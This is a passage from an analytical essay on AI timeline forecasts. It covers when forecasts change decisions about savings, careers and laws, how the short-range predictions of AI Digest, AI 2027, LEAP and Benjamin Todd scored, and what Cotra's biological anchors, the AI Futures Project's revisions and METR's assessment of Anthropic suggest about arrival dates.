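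Waiting for an answer can also lose more value than the answer adds. If a one-year delay cut B from 90 to 60, a person who waited for perfect information would average 0.3 × 60 = 18 units, less than the 20 they would get by preparing at once.

These calculations support Elmore's complaint about forecast updates. A new estimate that moves p from 30% to 40%, or to 20%, changes neither decision. Several people who replied to her had about the same view of which differences matter. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought that it matters for decisions whether timelines are two years, five years, twenty years or much longer, but that much finer distinctions often don't. David Manheim, another commenter, wrote that a government facing mass unemployment would need the same policies whether it had five years or seven, although the politics might differ.

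But the table shows the value of a forecast to only one decision maker, and many people can use the same forecast. An estimate worth three units to one student could be worth thousands in total to all the students in a similar position. tlevin also argued that empirical work on timelines had drawn the attention of people in government who would otherwise have focused on something else. A forecast can be useful to them even if it wouldn't change what Elmore does.

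### Savings, a career and a law

Suppose someone in their thirties is thinking of spending part of their retirement savings now, in case AI comes early. If the savings would have become useless, spending them now leaves the person 20 units better off. If not, it leaves them 30 units worse off, because they will be poorer in old age. Spending breaks even when the probability that the savings become useless is 30/(30 + 20), or 60%.

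Whether to spend retirement savings now depends on the probability that they become useless, which is different from the probability that AI comes early. AI could make everyone so rich that savings hardly matter, or it could kill everyone. It could also push down wages while shares rise in value, which would make savings more important than ever. If savings become useless in half of the cases where AI comes early, even a person who is certain of early arrival has only a 50% chance of being right to spend them. If that person needs better odds than that, no timeline forecast would justify spending. Someone who already has more than enough for retirement loses less by spending and would accept lower odds.

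Keeping enough cash to live on for six months can be worthwhile even for someone who is unlikely to lose their job to AI. If the fund is worth 60 units when AI takes the job and otherwise costs 5 units in lost returns, it breaks even when the probability of losing the job to AI is about 8%. People also lose jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, so the fund is sensible even for many people who expect AI to arrive late.

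The best career choice depends largely on how much someone gains by preparing longer. Benjamin Todd, who writes career advice on AI, commented under Elmore's post that people can get about ten times as much leverage by investing in skills, organizations or a movement. Suppose a quick route into AI policy does one unit of good regardless of when AI arrives, while a slow route through a doctorate does ten units if AI comes late and none if it comes early. The slow route is better on average if the chance of early arrival is below 90%, so it is better across the whole range from 15% to 60%. If the doctorate only doubles the person's effect, the limit drops to 50%, which is inside that range, so the forecast matters.

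People can sometimes change their plans so that the forecast matters less. Elmore disagreed with would-be activists who thought short timelines ruled out a doctorate, because students can do useful work before they graduate. She had organized other students while at Harvard. Suppose the fast route does one unit of good whenever AI comes, while the slow route does half a unit if AI comes early and two units if it comes late. The slow route is then better whenever the chance of early arrival is below two in three, so estimates from 15% to 60% all favor it.

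Laws are harder because people disagree about the stakes as well as the date. A law that makes AI companies report their safety tests might gain 50 units if AI comes early and lose 2 if it doesn't, so its break-even probability is about 4%. Hardly any forecast in this debate is low enough to make it a bad idea. Now suppose one voter thinks a pause in AI development would gain 900 units by preventing a catastrophe if AI comes early, and would otherwise lose 100 in missed benefits. This voter's break-even probability is 10%. A second voter agrees about the loss but thinks a pause would prevent very little and puts the gain at 20, which makes the break-even probability 83%. If both put the probability that AI comes early anywhere from 15% to 60%, the first supports the pause and the second opposes it, so a better timeline forecast would probably not change either vote.

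Even people who want a pause may need a forecast to decide when to ask for it. A commenter reported that the researcher Carl Shulman thinks pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest and a pause would matter most. Elmore answered that trying to time it is too clever, and that people need to have heard of the idea before a crisis makes them want it. If she is right, campaigners can start now regardless of when advanced AI arrives. Another commenter, calebp, thought a pause campaign would still have to decide how quickly to use its money and people, which depends on how soon the warning signs are likely to appear.

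Legislators could also pass a law now that takes effect only when an agreed sign appears. Suppose a voter would gain 100 units from an immediate pause if AI comes early and lose 100 if it doesn't, so the break-even probability is 50%. Suppose also that the sign always appears when AI is coming early, but late enough to reduce the gain to 80. It also appears by mistake in one-fifth of the other cases, so the average loss when AI isn't coming early falls from 100 to 20. The break-even probability is then 20/(80 + 20), or 20%, and the voter would gain on average from the law across most of the range from 15% to 60%. This calculation leaves out the cost of inspectors who can recognize the sign, whom the government would have to pay from the start.

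## How forecasts of one to two years have scored

Forecasters' records on AI so far should partly determine how much weight their probabilities of early arrival get. Nobody can score forecasts of the automated coder yet, but since late 2024 many of the same people have also predicted test scores, company revenues and public opinion a year or two ahead, and a good number of those predictions can now be checked.

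Forecasters' scores need a baseline for comparison. The easiest baseline to beat is a forecast that nothing will change, and a line drawn through past data is usually harder. If forecasters can't beat the line, a planner could do at least as well by spending a few minutes extending the past trend.

### The AI Digest survey

In December 2024, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI progress, asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, later worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the 421 responses. Most respondents came through the newsletter or posts on X, so they were not a representative sample. 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw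 more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
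| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks and on revenue. It was only slightly better on SWE-bench Verified, where it was off by 7 points and a forecast of no change would have been off by 9. On public concern, a forecast of no change would have been far more accurate than the median.

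The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual outcome among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered after, so the two errors roughly cancelled.

Epoch also read explanations from a few dozen respondents. On Cybench, some said the tasks looked hard, without checking how fast scores were rising. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a system good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents forecast too high a score, for reasons Epoch still thinks are broadly right, such as the effort companies put into that test. The best score reached only about 81%, although the models Epoch had run solved 87% of the problems between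 them.

The forecasts underestimated revenue the most. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was about $16 billion, or 3.4 times the stated figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure may explain 40% of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold in a year and many of the people who explained their answers had assumed it would double or triple.

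Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. They gave a 60% chance to a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity and 65% to the same rise for autonomy, and OpenAI made both changes. They gave only a 30% chance to a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which also happened. Many had doubted that AI could meaningfully help people with little training.

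Epoch concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on effects in the wider world, perhaps because they had less good data on those effects to extrapolate from. That is plausible, but the sample is tiny. Revenue and public concern are only two questions, and the forecasts were far too high on one and far too low on the other. The forecasters also did not do well on Cybench, which is a benchmark. The risk ratings depend on a company's judgment as well as on what its models can do. Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had somewhat overestimated benchmark progress and greatly underestimated revenue. She noted that people are usually accused of the opposite, underrating benchmark progress and overrating how useful AI will be.

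### AI 2027, graded by its authors

AI 2027 contains dated numbers as well as a story, so its authors could check how far events had kept up with it. They express the result as a percentage of the scenario's pace, where 100% means that events are on schedule and 200% means that they are moving twice as fast. For example, if the scenario has a quantity reach a certain level 12 months after publication and it actually takes 16, progress on that quantity is running at 12/16, or 75%, of the scenario's pace.

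Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that overall progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. To keep those seven from dominating the result, Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and combined the category scores, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The preference for categories, which lowered the grade, is reasonable because most of the disagreement about timelines concerns what AI can do with a given amount of computing power.

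Averaging the same data in different ways moves the forecast dates by up to a year, even if the pace stays constant. The scenario starts its final run from automated coding to superintelligence in early 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the run starts in late 2027. At 84% it starts in spring 2027, and at 58% in spring 2028.

Some of the separate results are hard to express as a pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5% and the prediction was 85%. For METR's 80% time horizon, the pace was either 104% or 66%. The higher figure compares the data with a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches the superhuman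 coder in March 2027, and the lower one compares the data with the faulty chart that the authors had shared. Both calculations are legitimate, but a reader who had seen only the chart would expect the lower figure.

AI 2027's forecast of how much AI tools would speed up AI research scored only 17%. In a reply on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, one of the graders explained that the low score mostly reflects a revised estimate of the starting point. When AI 2027 came out, METR had not yet published its trial in which AI tools seemed to slow developers down. In a comment under the grading, the AI Futures Project said it now thinks the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had once assumed for early 2025, though it remains very unsure of the figure. AI tools may therefore have improved at a good rate in 2025, but from a lower starting point than AI 2027 assumed.

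By July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo had more data and changed the overall figure to about 75%. The next month Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of 70% to 90%. They had also stopped counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025, most of which had been on pace. They disclosed these changes, but the figures from February and August are not directly comparable.

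They also graded the story in words, which leaves more room for leniency. In February they judged most of its predictions to be on pace, while admitting that some were already true when they published. But the scenario's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and they estimated the real lead at no more than two months. In their August update, they called the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss" because China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort. Their largest numerical error was about public concern, which had not risen at all in the survey they had chosen to track it. The AI Digest respondents made the same mistake.

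The people who wrote the predictions also decided what counts as fulfilling them, which is a weakness, but they published a spreadsheet with every resolution so others can redo the work. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from autumn 2025, gave the scenario a higher score than they did. It found the predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" and progress about one month behind the scenario after roughly half a year, which works out to a little over 80% of the predicted pace.

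A pace below 100% does not in itself mean the forecast failed, because the scenario described something close to the authors' most likely year, which came before their medians. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, about five years after publication, while the scenario reached that point in about two. If events had run uniformly slower than the scenario, his median would have corresponded to a pace of 35% to 40%. By this measure, progress in 2025 and early 2026 was slower than in the scenario but much faster than Lifland's median implied.

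### The LEAP panel

The AI Digest respondents and the AI 2027 team already expected fast progress. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey, puts new questions to a broader group in each round. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts for the August and September 2025 round: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The round also included 58 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,022 members of the public.

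*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even so, the great majority of forecasts predicted far less progress than the heads of AI companies, who were saying that superintelligence was imminent.

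The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* compares some of these forecasts with early results. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks or months of the survey closing.

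Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

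Questions about society are harder both to write and to answer. The outcome of one LEAP question about scenarios of AI progress depended on what the panel itself would later say, so a panelist's answer combined a view about AI with a view about the other panelists. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that many respondents had probably misread the question. The institute corrected its description of the results but said its main findings were unaffected.

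### Todd's comparison

Todd is on the panel and expected faster progress than most of its members. In October 2026 he checked his own and other people's forecasts against what had happened over the previous 18 months.

| Forecast | Typical panel answer | Todd's answer | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 14% (experts) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
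| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | not stated | 5.7% |
| Yearly rate of AI company revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The superforecasters' revenue forecast covers OpenAI and Anthropic, while Todd's covers the leading companies in general, so the two are not quite the same. Three of the five outcomes Todd forecast were inside his intervals or still on course to be, and his other two forecasts were much too low. His figure of 32% for FrontierMath was out of date almost at once, because the best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025. About eight months before Todd joined the panel, the AI Digest respondents had predicted that level for the end of 2025.

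Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that expecting whatever the leaders predicted for the next six months to happen in six to 18 months would have worked well. That is not very impressive, because such a wide window is easy to hit. The ranking of the groups can also change. Superforecasters were marginally ahead of the experts on METR's time horizon in spring 2026.

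Mathematics was the largest surprise. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. He writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. The median LEAP expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to by 2040. Todd himself had given 7% by the end of 2027. Even if the solution holds up, this alone doesn't show that his number was unreasonable, since events with a probability of 7% happen about one time in 14. It is more telling that so few people gave a high probability.

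Todd's conclusion needs correcting because he scored most of these forecasts before their deadline. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low by September, but it can't prove too high until December. Early scoring therefore finds the underestimates first. Todd thought his $225 billion forecast might prove too optimistic, but in October it was too early to tell. The misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are so large that later results can't reverse them, but the split between forecasts that were too low and too high may look more even once the year is over.

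FrontierMath also changed in the middle of the period. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Before that, a model could have lost marks for a correct answer to a faulty problem, so some of the rise from 40% to 94% may be due to the update. The forecast of 32% was still too low, because scores on the older version had already passed it.

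The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other about extinction risk, supplies a longer record. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%.

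The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also reports that these forecasters, who underestimated progress in AI, expected far too much progress in clean energy. The median expert forecast was that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast was 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Someone who adjusted all technology forecasts toward faster progress in 2022 would have improved the AI forecasts but made the carbon removal forecasts worse.

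### Would a line on a chart have done as well?

On those 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, which were to predict "no change" or to extend the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but it did not beat the trend. The institute points out that the questions suited simple rules, because many of them concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. AI benchmark scores change quickly, so "no change" would have predicted them very badly, and the trend is the more serious rule to compare forecasters with.

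METR's time horizon allows a rough test of short-range forecasts. The leading model of March 2025 had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. A forecaster could have extended the trend from there at several rates, depending on which doubling time they took from the earlier data.

| Doubling time | May 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's long-run trend) | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 4.5 months (central estimate in AI 2027) | 2.2 hours | 6.3 hours |
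| 3.5 months (METR's trend from 2024 onward) | 4 hours | 16 hours |

The measured figure for May 2026 was 3.1 hours, between the two faster lines, though the comparison is approximate because METR revised its set of tasks in the meantime. Extending the recent trend would have given a good forecast, while extending the long-run trend would have given one that was too low by a factor of three. In March 2025 nobody could tell from the chart which trend would hold. It was still unclear in April 2026, because the record of an hour and a half was below the 4.5-month line. Within three weeks, one new model moved the record above that line.

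Extrapolation therefore still requires a forecaster to choose which trend to extend. Todd says that this was his main mistake. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older rate, so he often put his forecast halfway between the two, and the faster rate continued. The LEAP medians of April 2026, which came from several hundred panelists, are close to what the slower trend gives, though it is the oldest and simplest extrapolation. They imply growth from an hour and a half to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, or one doubling every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate. The faster trend was already proving more accurate.

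Trend lines have also failed to predict scores. Epoch's own tests put o3 at 18.7% on FrontierMath, and the best model a year later was at 40.7%. A straight line through those two points reaches about 63% at the end of 2026. That is twice Todd's forecast but still more than 30 points below the score in September. Percentage scores are also hard to extrapolate. Todd had treated a move from 10% to 12% as comparable to one from 2% to 4%, and later realized that doubling from 2% is equivalent to doubling from 10% to 20%.

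None of this yet tests AI 2027's assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. Through 2025 its curve stayed close to the faster lines, so the data could fit all of them, but they separate at the end of 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that a typical run on the AI 2027 schedule reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by then, compared with 16 hours on the fastest line in the table. In October Todd thought his forecast of six hours was still on track. If he is right, assuming shorter doublings made this forecast much worse than a straight line would have been, though Lifland and Kokotajlo had also warned that long horizons would become harder to measure.

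Revenue is the only measure on which the scenario now looks too cautious. AI 2027 projected that its leading company would be earning at a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, and by Todd's account Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### When many forecasters make the same mistake

Combining many forecasts helps because errors in opposite directions offset each other, which is why the median did so well in the 2022 tournament. But combining forecasts can't remove an error that everyone shares. More than 300 people forecast AI revenue for AI Digest, and their median was only about half of the true figure. Of those who gave an 80% interval, only 58% had the outcome inside it, because the one result surprised many of them at once. In spring 2026, experts, superforecasters and the public gave median forecasts of METR's time horizon that were within half an hour of each other. Their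 agreement might have reassured a reader, but METR's measured time horizon reached that range before the survey closed.

The questions are also connected, because a single strong model can raise the scores for coding, hacking and mathematics in the same week. Epoch found that results on the five AI Digest benchmarks tend to rise together. Five good forecasts for 2025 are therefore closer to one success than to five. The run of underestimates in 2026 may likewise be largely a single mistake about whether the faster trend would last. Todd thinks he had corrected this mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards. If progress slows, forecasters who have all just made that correction could all overestimate it.

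In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Across the five benchmarks, the early group had a mean forecasting score of −0.014 and the late group +0.059, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.39).

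Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take decades, if they think the benchmarks leave out most of what matters. Epoch gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. The two disagree much more about what a high score means than about how soon AI will reach it. In the 2022 tournament, too, people's accuracy on the questions that now have answers had almost no correlation with their beliefs about the risk of extinction by 2100.

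## What can be learned about arrival dates before they resolve

Nobody can score a forecast of when the automated coder will arrive until it does, but planners have to decide before then how far to trust the forecast. Older long-range forecasts offer some help, since a few can now be checked against events and researchers have measured the trends behind others. Revisions also provide early evidence, because a forecaster who keeps moving a date in the same direction, or back and forth without becoming more certain, may be handling new information badly.

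### The biological anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median arrival date was about 2050. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation, wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that nothing except his trust in other people's judgment had influenced his view of timelines more than her method.

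Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and how long companies would need to reach that amount. She couldn't measure this requirement directly, so she took a weighted average of several guesses, most of them based on biology. One started from the computation a human brain performs, and another from the computation of all animal brains over evolutionary history. Her growth rate included both larger training runs and better algorithms, which achieve more with the same hardware. Forecasters call the product of the two "effective compute".

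Scott Alexander compared Ajeya Cotra's growth rates with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Another reviewer, John Crox, had collected the Epoch figures.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
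| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

By Alexander's account, the forecast had to cover growth of about twelve factors of ten. That takes nearly 22 years at 3.6 times a year and less than 12 years at 10.7 times. Correcting only the figure for algorithms reduces the time to 13 years, so that figure accounts for most of the error. Cotra's full model is more complicated than this division, but it is sensitive to the same figure. Using Epoch's growth rates in Tom Davidson's model, a later version of hers, moves its date from 2043 to 2030.

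Cotra had warned that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress" of the four main parts of her model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019, which found that the computation needed to match the 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. She lowered this rate because researchers had been working directly on image recognition, whereas nobody could yet work directly on transformative AI. Without her adjustment, the simple calculation still gives 18 years, so the adjustment explains less of the error than the study does. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image recognizer had become easy.

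The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained early on that a complicated model like Cotra's could depend on one or two rough guesses, such as the one for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, objected that Cotra had used single values for inputs like this one, which made the result too certain. If she had let yearly algorithmic progress range from 1.3 to 3 times, that input alone would have made the simple calculation's result range over nine years. Instead, her model gave only about an 8% chance that companies could afford enough computation by 2030.

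A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had shaped Cotra's forecast, and that if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that she had only one relevant study to work from, which left her little choice. The reader pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes to the model, and none was simply a higher figure for algorithmic progress. She had also written that the changes came largely from more thought and conversation, not from events. The reader admitted that the suspicion is hard to test. The same suspicion applies to forecasters now, many of whose colleagues expect very early dates.

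Alexander calls Cotra's date twenty years too late, but transformative AI in her sense has not arrived, so he is judging an old forecast by newer ones. The growth rates are a firmer basis for criticism because people have measured them. With those rates, her model would have given a date around 2030, but this doesn't establish that 2030 is right, because nobody has been able to check how much computation transformative AI requires.

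### A theorem expected in 2054

A more recent forecast was about 28 years too late. In the December 2024 survey that Todd cites, AI researchers' median date for AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checkable proof of one of the prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

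The proof came 23 months after the survey. A median thirty years away doesn't mean that the respondents thought this impossible. If someone with that median gives the event the same chance every year, the chance within two years is

1 − 0.5^(2/30) = 4.5%

It is more likely that most respondents misjudged how fast AI was improving at mathematics than that they were reasonable and unlucky. Events with a 4.5% chance do happen about one time in 22, but Todd writes that by October 2026 AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, which bad luck with a single theorem doesn't explain well. If the survey meant an AI working alone, a somewhat later date might be justified, because Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, but a date in the 2050s hardly would be.

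Researchers' long-range forecasts can also change sharply between surveys and with the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Respondents asked about automating every occupation gave a median of 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the 69-year difference must come mostly from the wording.

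Experienced forecasters were not much more consistent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for "advanced AI", with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, while experts gave a median of 2046. The definition required a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions in many fields, write code at the level of a job interview and learn an old Atari game within 100 hours of play. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the results of a follow-up survey a few months later. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072, a larger difference than two extra years can explain.

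Hadshar also warns that superforecasters earned their reputation on near-term questions, and that there is little evidence about how accurately anyone can forecast decades ahead.

### Accuracy at a distance

Most of the existing evidence comes from world politics. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's earlier research fell towards chance at about five years. Tetlock and three colleagues qualified this in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), using forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster over longer horizons for border changes, where specialists had no advantage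 at short range.

If the same pattern holds for AI, long-range forecasts may have some value, because AI experts did better than superforecasters on the benchmark questions from 2022 that now have answers. But Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly. Few countries acquire nuclear weapons in any decade, so forecasters who predict little change are usually right, but the same prediction about AI in 2020 would have been very wrong.

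Past errors are better evidence for wide intervals than for moving the median earlier, because they have gone in both directions. Recent forecasts mostly gave dates that now look too late, but older ones erred the other way. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Someone forecasting in 2020 who had noticed only the field's excessive optimism up to 1985 would have moved their dates later, which now looks like the wrong correction.

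### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts often enough for outsiders to follow the revisions. The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts, grouped by milestone. The entries for November 2026 give the year in which both thought arrival likely.

| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | April 2025 | not given | 2030 |
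| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| AGI | November 2025 | about 2030 | 2035 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AGI | April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| Automated coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
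| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | end of 2028 | not given |
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

Both forecasters moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Comparing entries for different milestones can hide the size of a change. Lifland's date moved from January 2030 to 2027 between August and November 2026, but this difference of two or three years understates the change because the November date is for a harder milestone.

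Reasons for revising a forecast differ in quality. In July 2025, Lifland pushed his median AGI date out by two years. The AI Futures Project attributes the change to corrections to the timelines model and to METR's finding that AI tools seemed to slow developers down. The corrections were permanent, but METR's result was out of date within about a year.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their median dates for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project cited METR's updated tasks and results from three new AI models, which had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes about 1.6 doublings,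 or a little over six months at his new doubling time, so roughly a third of his revision may have come from lowering the requirement and most of the rest from the trend.

The August revision was smaller but changed the method. The team had become unhappy with time horizons, partly because nobody knew what horizon the automated coder would need, so they added forecasts from company revenue and from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland and colleagues assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, with a doubling time of five months for the part above one, and thought the automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above one has to grow from 1 to 19, so the wait is

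5 × log₂(19/1) = 21 months

which gives May 2028. The answer depends heavily on the first number. METR's attempt to repeat its trial had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because of who had dropped out. Starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030. Anthropic's employees had reported an uplift of 4 in April, and the growth in their answers, after a correction for one unusually strong model, implied a doubling time of 3.5 months. Those figures give mid-2027, even if uplift had not grown at all between April and August.

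Kokotajlo found it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date. He had chosen the inputs without calculating the results, which makes the agreement more meaningful, although the team acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased. The team also began forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this. Leaving out possible government restrictions makes a date earlier without any new evidence about AI, so some of the August change may not reflect a change of mind.

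### The evidence from inside Anthropic

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all came to think that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The biggest reason they give in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its AI for free.

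METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures:

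| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR overall | 1.3 to 3 times |

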